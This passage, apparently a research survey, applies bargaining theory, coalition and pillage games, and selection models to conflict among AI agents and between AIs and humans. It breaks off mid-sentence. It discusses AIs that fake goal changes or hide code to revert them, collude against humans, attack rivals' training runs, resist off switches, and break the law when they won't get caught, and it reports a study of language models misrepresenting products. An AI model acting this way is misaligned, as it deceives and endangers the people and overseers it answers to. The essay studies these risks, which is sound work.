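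### Can the weaker side concede in advance?

Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), argued that power shifts everyone foresees should not cause major wars. A rising state will press its demands whenever it expects to gain from doing so, and its rival will grant them as the balance changes, so grievances never build up. They also argued that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, power shifts cause small wars, mainly because the two sides weigh the changing risks differently, and some of these small wars grow into major ones when other states join.

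This is a good reason for B not to attack. B would get only 2 by fighting today, and it can expect much better terms if it waits. But A is the one with a reason to attack, because keeping the peace would mean making concessions to B later.

The two theories disagree partly because they make different assumptions about who can start a war. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes, explains that in Kim and Morrow's model war breaks out only if both sides are willing to fight. The declining state can resist a challenge, but it can't start a war alone. This assumption fits some disputes between states, but an AI that can wipe a rival's servers doesn't need the rival's consent. The notes also find that the effect of the declining state's attitude to risk can reverse under a different, equally plausible formula for how much it values each outcome.

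The expected cost of war also deters less than Kim and Morrow suggest. If war cost each side 0.3 per period instead of 0.1, attacking now would be worth only 4 to A. But A would also have no way to threaten B next period, so B could then take everything, and peace would be worth at most 1 to A. If B sets the terms, A is deterred only when war costs each side at least 0.6 per period, a combined cost greater than the whole pie. If the bargaining favoured A as much as possible, a cost of about 0.17 each could be enough.

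Kim and Morrow's account works much better when the shift is slow. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30% over ten periods, four points at a time. B can then keep the peace by giving A 96% of the pie in the first period, 92% in the second, and so on down to 60% in the tenth, after which A gets 20% forever. In every period, A does as well by accepting as by fighting.

### Slow shifts that last

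Krainin found that slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they last long enough. Powell's condition compares only one period with the next, so it might wrongly suggest that gradual change is always safe.

We can see why by splitting the fall in A's strength into two steps, from 70% to 50% and then to 30%. Neither step meets Powell's condition. But even if B gives A the whole pie for two periods, and A then gets the most that anyone can credibly promise it, peace is worth only

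1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 4 = 5.14.

A still does better by attacking at the start. A can accept the first step only if it expects good terms afterwards, and the second step rules those terms out.

In this example, peace is possible only if the fall takes at least four periods, or seven if B sets the terms. The required length depends on how heavily the agents discount the future, because they must value a payoff at the end of the shift at no more than two thirds of the same payoff today, or half if B sets the terms. With δ at 0.99, the fall has to take at least 41 or 69 periods respectively. A shift that looks gradual to people could therefore be too fast for very patient AI agents. Making decisions more often doesn't help, because the shift then spans more periods but δ is closer to 1 in each.

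### Humans, AIs and their successors

According to Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI mostly asked whether the two would fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that the risk of war is substantial with AIs whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly at a human level. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would lose so little in a war that bargaining theory would no longer apply.

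Humans are in A's position. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and the systems may start to improve themselves. Humans therefore can't rely on an AI to keep a bargain once it is much stronger. Some bargains would also shift the balance of power. For example, an AI would become a little stronger if humans let it improve itself a little, and weaker if it accepted an off switch.

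Goldstein adds two other causes of war. Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, no such war has ever happened, and the two might interpret evidence very differently. They might also struggle to keep a war limited. Human armies rely on obvious limits, such as rivers, borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. But AIs may have no civilians or cities, and then humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own. Goldstein notes that tit-for-tat requires each side to be able to do to the other something like what the other did to it.

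The AI Safety Book, a textbook, lists shifting power among the factors that could promote conflict between AI agents, as well as between AIs and humans. An older AI facing a newer one is in much the same position as humans facing AI, and it might lose its lead even faster.

The other two causes probably matter less between AIs. Agents that can inspect each other's code have less room to disagree about who would win, although they would still lack past wars to learn from. Two AIs that both run in data centres can also retaliate in kind. AIs with very different designs might not be able to, for example if one ran in a few huge data centres and the other on millions of phones.

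### Ways to prevent the attack

The most direct remedy is for B to make its promise verifiable. Suppose B promises A 70% of the pie forever. If B keeps its promise, A gets 7. If B breaks its promise next period, A gets 0.7 today and 0.2 per period afterwards, for a total of 2.5. War is worth 6 to A, so A should keep the peace only if it is at least 78% sure that the promise will hold.

Agents that can read each other's decision rules could be that confident about a program that never changes. But B may be growing stronger because it is about to replace itself with a more capable successor. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that constrain themselves in verifiable ways before they bargain, including by handing decisions to a successor. In this case, A would need to check a system that doesn't exist yet and may be better than either agent at finding ways around its constraints.

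A could also make a commitment of its own. Fearon notes that preventive war would be unnecessary if the declining side could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. Suppose A visibly commits to fight next period unless it gets 40% of the pie. B would get 60% by agreeing and the equivalent of 60% by fighting, so it has no reason to refuse. The commitment raises the value of peace to A from 2.8 to 4.6, which is Powell's limit. That still isn't enough here, but it would be if A's chance of winning fell only to 50%.

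Another remedy is for B to hand over now some of the chips or energy that would make it stronger, so that A's chance falls only to 66%. B would then get about 4 in total, compared with 2 if A attacked, so it has a selfish reason to limit its own rise. Handing over only today's pie would not be enough, since it is worth just 1 to A. States have done similar things by agreeing to demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programmes. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) showed that in a model without private information, shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over the things that determine their power.

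AI agents may be unusually well placed to do this, because B could easily copy its best algorithms to A. But an agent that gives away a source of power weakens its position in later negotiations. In a 1996 model of bargaining over such resources, Fearon found that if small transfers greatly change the military odds, the weaker side makes one concession after another until it has almost nothing left. If transfers change the odds less, the two sides usually reach a stable division. Powell adds that transferring a single pivotal resource, such as a mountain pass between two states, can cause a war if it changes the odds enough. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing, the odds have to shift by at least 25 percentage points. Agents would therefore do better to trade many small batches of chips than one decisive data centre.

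The agents could also merge their goals. If A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks, both could adopt a shared goal under which 70% of resources go to paperclips and 30% to thumbtacks. Both would do better than in a war, and B would have no reason to go back on the deal after it became stronger, because it would want the same division as A.

The way the agents combine their goals affects what gets made. An agent that values each paperclip at 0.7 and each thumbtack at 0.3 will make only paperclips if both take the same resources to make, because every paperclip is worth more to it. It would make no thumbtacks, which were B's original goal. To get a 70/30 split, the agents could instead maximize paperclips^0.7 × thumbtacks^0.3, which is zero if either product is missing.

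Merging also requires trust. Miller and colleagues worried about AIs that only pretend to change their goals, or that hide code to change them back, and A would again have to be about 78% sure that B's change was real and would last. A successful merger would bring peace without reciprocity, because neither agent would be holding back on condition that the other did the same.

Finally, B could grow more slowly. Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting AIs' ability to improve other AIs. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment in which people played a two-stage bargaining game and the declining side could accept an offer or fight. There were fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller. B would benefit from slowing down for the same reason it would benefit from handing over chips. But B also has a reason to speed up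 again as soon as it is strong enough to be safe. A can guard against this only if it can see a jump coming while it still has time to attack, and sudden, unpredictable gains in capability would make that difficult.

A might instead try to keep up with B. In the example, this is worthwhile only if it takes less than a fifth of the pie per period from A, because that is all the two agents save by avoiding war. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered a similar problem. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that paying for this indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

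## Three or more agents that can form coalitions

Most of the cases so far had two agents, so an agent that got ahead had only one rival to deal with. When there are more, the others can unite against the strongest. In the San Diego talk, Millidge said coalition politics happens when one agent is stronger than any other but not stronger than all the others together.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren Millidge, 2026) develops this idea using multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization. A bigger empire can support more scientists and soldiers, which help it conquer more land, so a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually wins. Human opponents anticipate this and join forces against the leader. Millidge expects AIs to do the same. The leading AI could beat any one of its rivals but not several at once, and the likely result is a fairly stable oligopoly. In the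 games Millidge describes, though, some players lose everything in the early wars, and the survivors usually end up in two evenly matched blocs that never stop fighting.

### How far ahead is too far?

A coalition can restrain a leader only if the coalition is stronger. Suppose every agent's strength doubles every six months and allies' strengths add up. A leader that is a year ahead is four times as strong as each of its rivals, so four of them are needed to match it. Matching a leader takes 16 rivals if it is two years ahead and 64 if it is three years ahead. A large number of rivals is therefore less of a safeguard against the leader than one might expect, because the leader can offset a doubling in their number by getting another six months ahead.

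A leader's ability to hold off its rivals depends on how long its lead is compared with the doubling time. If strength doubled every month, a four-month lead would be enough to hold off 16 rivals. In January 2026, Millidge leaned slightly towards thinking that self-improvement would not be this rapid, because its returns seemed to be diminishing and training a successor commonly took three to six months. Millidge also thought that a cyberattack on competitors' training runs might be the quickest way to make a short lead permanent.

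The rivals also have to be willing to fight. Suppose the leader has a strength of 40 and five rivals have 12 each. Any four of them can contain the leader, so each would rather stay out and let the other four fight. If there are instead three rivals with 20 each, all three are needed, and the leader can break the coalition by buying off one.

### Surviving and keeping what you have

The idea that states restrain one another in this way is called balance-of-power theory. A balance might protect states' sovereignty or their resources, and the two are easily confused. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) call an international system stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. They use "resource stability" for the stronger condition that the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. A system in which states keep losing territory to one another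 but none disappears can be stable without being resource stable.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, modelled states that each have some of a divisible resource, with nobody to enforce agreements. Each state wants as much of the resource as possible, and the resource also determines who would win a fight. Niou and Ordeshook found at least one set of conditions under which a balance of power ensures that every state remains sovereign. They compared their model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, so they were showing only that such a world is possible.

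A weak agent might survive by giving some of its resources to a stronger one. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 units of computing power, and the side with more units always wins. Any two of them can beat the third. If A and B threaten C, C can offer A 10 units to call off the attack. A then has 50 units, the same as B and C together, so neither side can beat the other. B might still want to attack C, which is down to 15. But C would then have nothing to lose by giving A one more unit, which would make A strong enough to take everything from B too. This gives B a good reason to leave C alone, so C survives, though it has given up 40% of its computing power.

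Some agents can't even do this. Suppose three agents have 30 units each and a fourth has 10. Any two of the large agents have a majority, while one large agent and the small one together have only 40. So no winning coalition needs the small agent, and it doesn't have enough to lift a protector to 50. The three large agents may balance one another, but that balance doesn't help the small one.

### When any coalition can rob a weaker one

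C's escape depended on having time to make an offer. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) studies harsher conditions in "pillage games", which it presents as a model of Hobbesian anarchy. In these games, any coalition can take what a weaker coalition has, without losing anything itself or risking failure.

In the best-known version, an agent's power is its wealth. The agents who would gain from any change in holdings can force it through if they start with more total wealth than the agents who would lose. Agents whose holdings would stay the same don't take part.

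A coalition can force a change in any division of wealth except those in which one agent has everything or two agents have half each (Jung, 2008, *Spatial Pillage Game*). Game theorists call this set of exceptions the core.

Jordan's main result is about a larger collection of divisions, called a stable set. No division in a stable set can be forced directly into another one in the set, and every division outside it can be forced into one inside. Jordan proved that when wealth is power, there is exactly one stable set. It consists of the divisions in which each agent has either nothing or a share of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With three agents, the percentage splits are 100/0/0, 50/50/0 and 50/25/25, in any order.

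The original holdings of 40, 35 and 25 are not on this list, so they won't last. The table shows every stable division that some coalition can impose from those holdings in one step.

| Result (A / B / C) | Who gains | Who loses | Strength of winners against losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 / 0 | A and B | C | 75 to 25 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | A and C | B | 65 to 35 |
| 0 / 50 / 50 | B and C | A | 60 to 40 |
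| 50 / 25 / 25 | A | B | 40 to 35 |

In the first row, A and B take everything from C and stop at 50 each. A contributed more and might want a larger share, but if the split were 55 to 45, A could immediately take the rest from B. B therefore has a reason to insist on exactly half, and A has the same reason not to let B have more. A and B end up with equal shares even if neither has any sense of fairness.

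Jordan describes a stable set as an "endogenous balance of power", meaning that the balance comes from the agents' own holdings and not from any outside authority. A stable set preserves a pattern of power but doesn't protect each agent. In three of the four rows an agent loses everything, and in one of those it is A, the strongest. The theory doesn't predict which row will occur. Each agent should worry about being left out, so each has a reason to find a partner before the others do.

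If we assume the four results are equally likely, A would get 37.5 on average and B and C would get 31.25 each. C started with 25, so it would gain on average from these results if it had an insatiable goal. But if the agents have diminishing returns and value a share x at √x, all three would be better off keeping their starting shares. Even then, agreeing to keep them wouldn't be enough, because any two agents could gain by breaking the agreement.

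This result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers lose nothing by pillaging. A gains only 10 by joining B against C, so it would leave C alone if it lost more than 10 in the attack. Losses from conflict could therefore make many divisions last that aren't in Jordan's stable set, just as they made sharing possible between two agents with insatiable goals.

### Why an agent might defend its neighbour

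The fourth row is the most encouraging for the coexistence argument, because all three agents survive. But the 50/25/25 split doesn't look stable, because A, with 50, could take everything from B, with 25, while C stands aside.

However, C can see that if A robbed B, A would have 75 and C would have no chance against it. C therefore has a selfish reason to help B, and together they have 50, which is just enough to stop A. B will not help A attack C either, because if A gained anything at all, it would have more than half and could rob B next. Each weaker agent is safe because its defeat would endanger the other.

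Jordan showed that stable sets can always be understood as the divisions that last when agents share expectations about what each theft would lead to. This is probably the best support that pillage games offer for the third step of the coexistence argument, that the agents understand one another. Agents that looked only one move ahead wouldn't defend their neighbours.

Foresight also helps allies come together. Jung added regions to the wealth-is-power game, so agents could combine their strength only by gathering in one place. With four agents and two regions, no stable set exists. But when agents could forecast how each situation would develop, the lasting divisions of wealth were the same as without regions.

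*Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) describes a related game that is easy to confuse with the pillage game but has different stable divisions. Each player has votes in proportion to its wealth, and a coalition needs more than half of all the wealth to take anything. The stable set contains every division in which one player has exactly half, and every equal division among a number of players that is a power of two. A 50/30/20 division is therefore stable under dollar voting, but not in the pillage game, where the agent with 30 can rob the agent with 20 without a majority. A division that gives two agents a quarter each and four agents an eighth each is stable in the pillage game but not under dollar voting.

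### What counts as power

Which divisions last also depends on what makes a coalition strong. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2014) studies a version in which the larger coalition always wins and wealth only breaks ties. Counting everyone equally does not protect weak agents, because with three agents, any two can rob the third of whatever it has. The only stable divisions are those in which two agents have half each. The 50/25/25 division that kept everyone alive is no longer stable, because the two weaker agents can gang up on A.

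AI agents might also have advantages that nobody can take from them. Suppose A has 40 units of computing power, B and C have 60 together, and A's better algorithms add a fixed amount to its strength. If the algorithms are worth more than 20 units, A can beat B and C combined and take everything. A modest-looking advantage can therefore let the strongest agent defeat a coalition of all the others.

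*Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) examines a game with one very strong agent and three weak ones. The strong agent can take everything except at four special divisions of the wealth, where the rules give the weak agents just enough extra strength to match it. The only division in the core is the one where the strong agent owns everything. But the game has two stable sets, each containing that division and two of the special ones. With more agents, similar games can have more stable sets, up to 1,024 with 31 agents.

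The special divisions are artificial, but the result is a useful warning that knowing exactly how strong everyone is may not settle which arrangements the agents will respect. They may also need shared expectations about which thefts the others will tolerate. Two groups of AI agents with identical capabilities could protect different divisions of wealth because they started with different expectations.

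### A Leviathan made of AIs

So far the agents have formed coalitions only when it suited them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) proposes a more permanent coalition, an AI "Leviathan" (named after Hobbes's book), in which many AIs delegate some of their power to a group that protects them and punishes defectors. Hendrycks doubts that AIs will be unselfish by default, and thinks such a group may be the best defence against an AI that tries to take control.

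The proposal draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a reverse dominance hierarchy. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with the females he chooses. Humans have often avoided this by banding together against would-be tyrants, and weapons helped because they let a small person defeat a large one. Boehm's account allows for people who want power themselves. Hendrycks cites another anthropologist, Harold Schneider, who thought that everyone would like to be in charge but that people settle for equality when they can't be.

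This would address a problem with Hobbes's own solution: no authority stands above the most powerful AI agents. The agents themselves would be that authority. Hendrycks recommends preparing early by building systems that let AIs with different goals cooperate openly. By contrast, the internet's designers left security until later, and engineers have been patching it for decades.

Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan works only as long as no agent is stronger than all the others combined. Wealth and power are often extremely concentrated, and Hendrycks cites eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of humanity. If power among AIs were this concentrated, the Leviathan might be useless. Weaker AIs might also have no equivalent of the weapons that helped small humans against larger ones, because an AI with few vulnerabilities would be hard for them to destroy.

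The coalition itself could also turn predatory. Hendrycks is mainly worried that AIs would collude against humans, but they could equally well collude against other AIs. Suppose a Leviathan defeats a dominator and its five members now have 20 units each. If they then play by Jordan's rules, this equal division will not last, because four of them can rob the fifth and have 25 each. Those four then have a purely selfish reason to leave each other alone. If three of them robbed the fourth, each would have a third of the total, but any two could then rob the one remaining, and none of the three could be sure of not being the victim.

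The members might prevent this if they could read one another's decision rules. Each could adopt a program that defends any member under attack, as long as the others have adopted it too, so the four who might have robbed a member would defend it instead. But a program could just as easily defend members and help rob everyone else. The open communication that Hendrycks wants AIs to have would help them build either kind of group, much as good communication would have helped Wiseman's shipping companies keep newcomers out.

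Hendrycks accepts that a Leviathan replaces the risk from one powerful agent with risks from the whole system, but finds it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less dangerous than one powerful agent. Differing goals should make collusion harder, but pillage games suggest that we should not rely on this too much. A and B robbed C because each wanted half, even though they had no goals in common.

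### Why one side often wins everything

Some economists doubt that balances of power are normal. *Intervention and Peace* (Levine and Modica, 2017) models two societies fighting over a region with no mountains or seas to protect them. In each period, one society may take a unit of land from the other. The stronger society is more likely to do so, and gaining land makes it stronger. Eventually one society wins several times in a row by luck, and then it needs less luck to keep winning. In the model, the region spends most of its time under a hegemony, where one society controls everything. If one society uses its resources more effectively in war, it will usually be the hegemon.

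An advantage can grow quickly. Suppose two agents have ten data centres between them. One data centre changes hands at a time, and each agent's chance of winning it equals its current share of the ten. An agent with six has a 75% chance of ending up with all ten. With seven, the chance is 91%, and with eight it is 98%. If each agent starts with five, one of them has all ten after about nine exchanges on average.

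Levine and Modica support the model with historical data. A single state ruled China about 72% of the time from 221 BCE onwards, ancient Egypt for 87% of 1,617 years, and Persia for 84% of 1,201 years. The two big exceptions are India and, after the fall of Rome, continental Europe. Levine and Modica attribute these to interference by outsiders who could attack the region but were hard to attack in return. England, protected by the sea, repeatedly supported the weaker side on the continent. Invaders from central Asia repeatedly attacked India across deserts and mountains.

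*Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) argues that theory and the historical record both count against the view, held by many scholars of international relations, that military competition naturally produces a balance of power. If Levine and Modica are right, Europe was unusual, and its balance depended partly on a country that its neighbours couldn't easily conquer. This is a problem for Millidge, whose main historical example of coalitions restraining a leader is Europe in the 17th and 18th centuries. Krainin and Wiseman's finding that war among very patient countries spreads to all of them, however many there are, is not much more reassuring.

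Millidge's reply is that the 2017 model has only two contestants, so it can't show what happens when several unite against a leader. Millidge also points out that ancient states communicated slowly and often cared about things other than relative power, while players in a game talk instantly and play to win. AI agents would communicate more like the players. That should make it easier for them to notice a growing threat and respond together, but it would also make it easier to organise a joint attack on a weak neighbour.

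An outsider's strength also matters. In the data-centre example, suppose an outsider always supports the weaker agent with the equivalent of three data centres. This puts the weaker agent ahead, by seven to six, when the split is six to four, but not when it is seven to three. The outsider can prolong the contest, but it can't save an agent that has fallen far behind. To put the weaker agent ahead even at nine to one, the outsider would have to contribute the equivalent of more than eight data centres. Levine and Modica similarly found that intervention in general tends to prolong wars, but that sufficiently strong intervention can produce a cold peace between hostile neighbours. Without intervention, one side usually wins fairly soon, and there is peace because the loser can no longer resist.

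Among AI agents, an outsider would need access to the others' systems while its own were very hard to reach, perhaps because it ran on separate hardware with its own power supply. It would also need to have no wish to take over the region, or no way to do so.

A balance of power can also preserve agents that treat others badly. Levine and Modica's 2022 model distinguishes "inclusive" societies, where merchants hold more power, from "extractive" ones, where soldiers hold more power and take more from everyone else. It assumes that extractive societies usually win when the two kinds fight. If outsiders are weak, a single extractive hegemony tends to emerge, as in China after the Mongol conquests. Strong outsiders make a balance more likely, but whether the surviving societies are inclusive depends on military technology. In Europe, cannons meant that a small force behind a wall could no longer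 defend a city. The need for large forces gave merchants more reason to fight for an inclusive society and soldiers less reason to set up an extractive one. India also had strong outsiders, but Levine and Modica argue that modern military technology arrived only with the British, so the balance there was between extractive societies.

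## Restrained agents competing against unrestrained ones

So far, the agents have mostly decided for themselves whether to hold back. But developers copy the AI agents that do well and drop the ones that do badly. An agent that keeps its promises could therefore disappear because a less honest rival earned more, even if it never had a reason to break a promise itself. Restraint can last under these conditions only if restrained agents do at least as well as unrestrained ones.

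### Why agents with fewer scruples might win

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents different rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law. Another tells its agent not to get caught unless the fine would be smaller than the profit. The second agent may not break the law often, but it can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. It will generally earn more, so other companies will copy it.

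Competition between restrained and unrestrained agents counts as natural selection under three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs can meet these conditions without reproducing, because developers imitate and build on successful systems. Even a small advantage can matter if generations are short. If unscrupulous agents start as 1% of the population and spread 1% faster per generation, they become the majority after about 460 generations. That takes 38 years if a generation lasts a month, but less than three weeks if it lasts an hour.

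Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are very weak. Domestication also meets them, and people have bred animals to be docile. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, even ruthless competition could favour obedient ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and even sycophantic, the opposite of domineering. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. The coexistence argument is about agents that may have nobody with the power to decide which of them are copied, so domestication gives it only limited support.

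People may also reward bad behaviour without meaning to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour in each model, such as misrepresenting products, and found an increase in nine of the ten cases, even when they told the models to stay truthful. However, most of the rates were low. One model misrepresented products in 0.9% of its sales pitches before training and at most 1.4% afterwards. The version with the 1.4% rate also won almost no extra customers, so it's not clear that dishonesty made the models more successful.

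Having fewer scruples can also be risky for a whole family of agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers copies of an agent that all face the same conditions. In 80% of generations, only copies that complete a task multiply, and in the other 20%, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. Each copy has the best odds if it always does the task, but if they all do, the family dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. Its chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1%. In the long run, the family grows fastest if 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule.

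This might apply to AI agents if a regulator could ban every copy of a model after one serious violation. But some restraint helps in this example only because the environment sometimes rewards it. In a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, restraint slows the family's growth. Brennan and colleagues also found that later training of this kind can erode an agent's learned restraint. A built-in prohibition would survive this training, even if the prohibition turned out to be a mistake.

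### Values that care only for expansion

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values could survive competition in the very long run. He separated two problems that people often confuse. The first is competition that leaves all the competitors worse off, such as an arms race. They would all gain from an agreement to stop, so agents that can make credible commitments might solve this problem. He was more worried about the second, which is competition that puts good values at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting anything.

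The usual reason for optimism is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Paul Christiano brought into discussions of AI. It holds that an agent with good values can gain resources the same way a ruthless competitor does, then use them differently at the end. Suppose two agents start out equal. One grows by 10% per period, and the other grows by 9% because it spends some of its gains on things it cares about. The slower agent has 29% of their combined resources after 100 periods and about 1% after 500. It could avoid falling behind by investing everything now and spending later, as a patient paperclip maximizer would.

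Copying may not work against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A paperclip maximizer would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it could agree with other agents to slow down. A locust gains nothing from such an agreement because it wants to burn resources.

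This hardest version of the problem depends on several assumptions:

- Developers can point AI at good values as easily as at any others. (If they can't, good values face an extra disadvantage, which Carlsmith sets aside.)
- An agent can be extremely intelligent and still have a locust's values.
- Burning resources wastefully gives an agent a real advantage in seizing more.
- An agent that reaches some resources first can't defend them cheaply.
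- Someone creates a locust, or competition produces one, and nobody stops it while it is still weak.

Carlsmith did not claim to know that all of these are true, and admitted that choosing the most troublesome competitor imaginable was a bit of a cheat. One commenter thought there was an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, in which case locusts would be much less of a threat. But Carlsmith also listed more ordinary disadvantages, which competitors other than locusts could benefit from. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, may have vulnerable humans to protect, or may stop to consider whether its plans are right.

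Reciprocity might still work with a locust in some cases. A locust cares about anything that slows its growth, so it would leave a neighbour alone if it would lose more growth by attacking than it would gain. But it doesn't have diminishing returns, and it won't give anything up to avoid waste unless the waste slows it down. Peace would therefore depend almost entirely on the neighbour's defences. Carlsmith's own solution is to stop such agents from becoming powerful, though he worries about how much control this would give whoever stopped them.

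### An AI that cannot defect

Hendrycks treats a constraint as a loss of options, but a constraint that others can see may also change how they behave. Ao and Wu (2026) studied this in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, using a one-off prisoner's dilemma between people who have AIs acting for them. In their model, people's preferences evolve, not the AIs themselves.

Some of these people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate as long as the other side does too. Nobody can see which type anyone else is. The payoffs are the same as earlier, with R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, T = 5 for exploiting a cooperator, and S = 0 for being exploited. Conditional cooperators also get a bonus b when both sides cooperate, and Ao and Wu set b at 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth 6 to a conditional cooperator, more than the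 5 from exploiting someone.

If the other side cooperates with probability q, a conditional cooperator gets 6q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if q is at least

κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S) = 1/(6 − 5 + 1) = 0.5.

Selfish people always defect. So if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, none of them can be confident enough to cooperate. Everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1, even if 40% would have liked to cooperate.

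Now suppose people can choose a "moral AI", which is only able to cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can do either. Each side sees the other's choice of AI before acting. Selfish people never choose the moral AI here, because they would lose the option to defect. For a conditional cooperator, the moral AI has one advantage and one disadvantage:

- Against a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI, it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, which is worth 6 instead of 1.
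- Against a selfish person, it gets exploited, for a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

The possible gain is five times the possible loss, so some people will adopt the moral AI if conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population. If they make up 40%, then 70% of them adopt it. Beyond that point, too few conditional cooperators with unconstrained AIs are left for another adopter to win over.

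At first this helps almost everyone. Not counting the bonus, conditional cooperators average a payoff of 1.31 instead of 1. But selfish people average 2.12, because 28% of the people they meet have an AI that can't defect. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher payoff, again not counting the bonus, becomes more common. So the share of conditional cooperators falls, and use of the moral AI falls with it.

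| Conditional cooperators as a share of the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 17% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The decline stops when conditional cooperators make up one sixth of the population. At that point, nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, everyone would have defected from the start, but 40% of the population would still have been conditional cooperators.

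This argument reaches a conclusion similar to Hendrycks's for almost the opposite reason. The constraint makes the moral AI worth choosing, but the AI's success changes the population, which causes it to lose its users.

The share of conditional cooperators falls further when people can see each other's choice of AI more often. If they can see it only 80% of the time, the moral AI is less useful, and the decline stops at about 21% of the population. An AI whose constraint fails 10% of the time is slightly more attractive, because its user sometimes gets to exploit someone, so the decline goes further, to 15.5%.

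This is surprising because transparency was so helpful to Gauthier's constrained maximizers. It helped them because they cooperated only with other cooperators and defected against anyone they recognized as a straightforward maximizer. The moral AI can't defect against anyone, so being easy to read also shows other agents that they can exploit it.

### When users can refuse to deal

Ao and Wu then let people refuse to deal with someone after seeing that person's AI, in which case both sides get a payoff lower than 3. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Even selfish people go along with this, because nobody would deal with them otherwise. Everyone gets 3, and the number of conditional cooperators stops falling. It doesn't return to its earlier level, because selfish people do just as well.

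The right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators and both sides get 0.5 if either refuses. The original equilibrium is still possible, because a moral-AI user who meets someone with an unconstrained AI has a one-in-six chance of facing a fellow conditional cooperator and getting 6. That chance is worth 1 on average, so the user takes the risk rather than refusing and getting 0.5.

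Refusing can also put cooperators at a disadvantage when they are rare. If they are only 10% of the population, there is an equilibrium in which they all use the moral AI and deal only with each other. They then average 0.75, while selfish people, who deal with one another, average 0.95. The cooperators spend most of their time turning people away, and in the model they can't look for someone else.

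Ao and Wu proved that conditional cooperators never do better than selfish people in any equilibrium of this version. Whether they do equally well depends on what people expect of one another. A developer that wanted the good equilibrium would have to persuade people that everyone else would refuse to deal with unconstrained AIs.

### Millidge's reply from evolution

Millidge thinks this kind of pessimism underestimates cooperation, which is a good way to compete and gave rise to human moral feelings. Even envy is useful, because it makes people resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Other animals also show affection, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge doubts that it depends on anything unique to humans.

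Millidge also doubts that one ruthless type would take over. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which other types gain more by specializing against a type once it becomes very common. Millidge compares this to weaker agents uniting against a leader.

But a diverse population can still lack restraint. Hendrycks points out that male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. A male that cared for every cub would leave fewer of his own. Evolution produced this behavior as well as human kindness, and the cubs could offer the male nothing that would make sparing them worthwhile.

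AIs might also have less need of allies than humans did. A commenter on the transcript of the talk noted that an AI with more chips can make more copies of itself, which a human tribe could never do. It could build a large group without including anyone who wanted something different. Another commenter thought that human cooperativeness works while humans are the only players, but that fast, selfish replicators could easily exploit it. Millidge appears to have replied, agreeing that competition doesn't always lead to goodness and claiming only that it can, as it did in human evolution. That seems right, but it leaves open whether competition among AIs would do so.

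### Choosing whom to deal with

An agent that cooperates with everyone it meets does worse than one that always defects. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 3x on average and a defector gets 5x + (1 − x), which is always more.

Choosing partners can reverse this. Suppose each agent has a chance r of dealing with one of its own kind, and otherwise deals with someone at random. Cooperators then do better if

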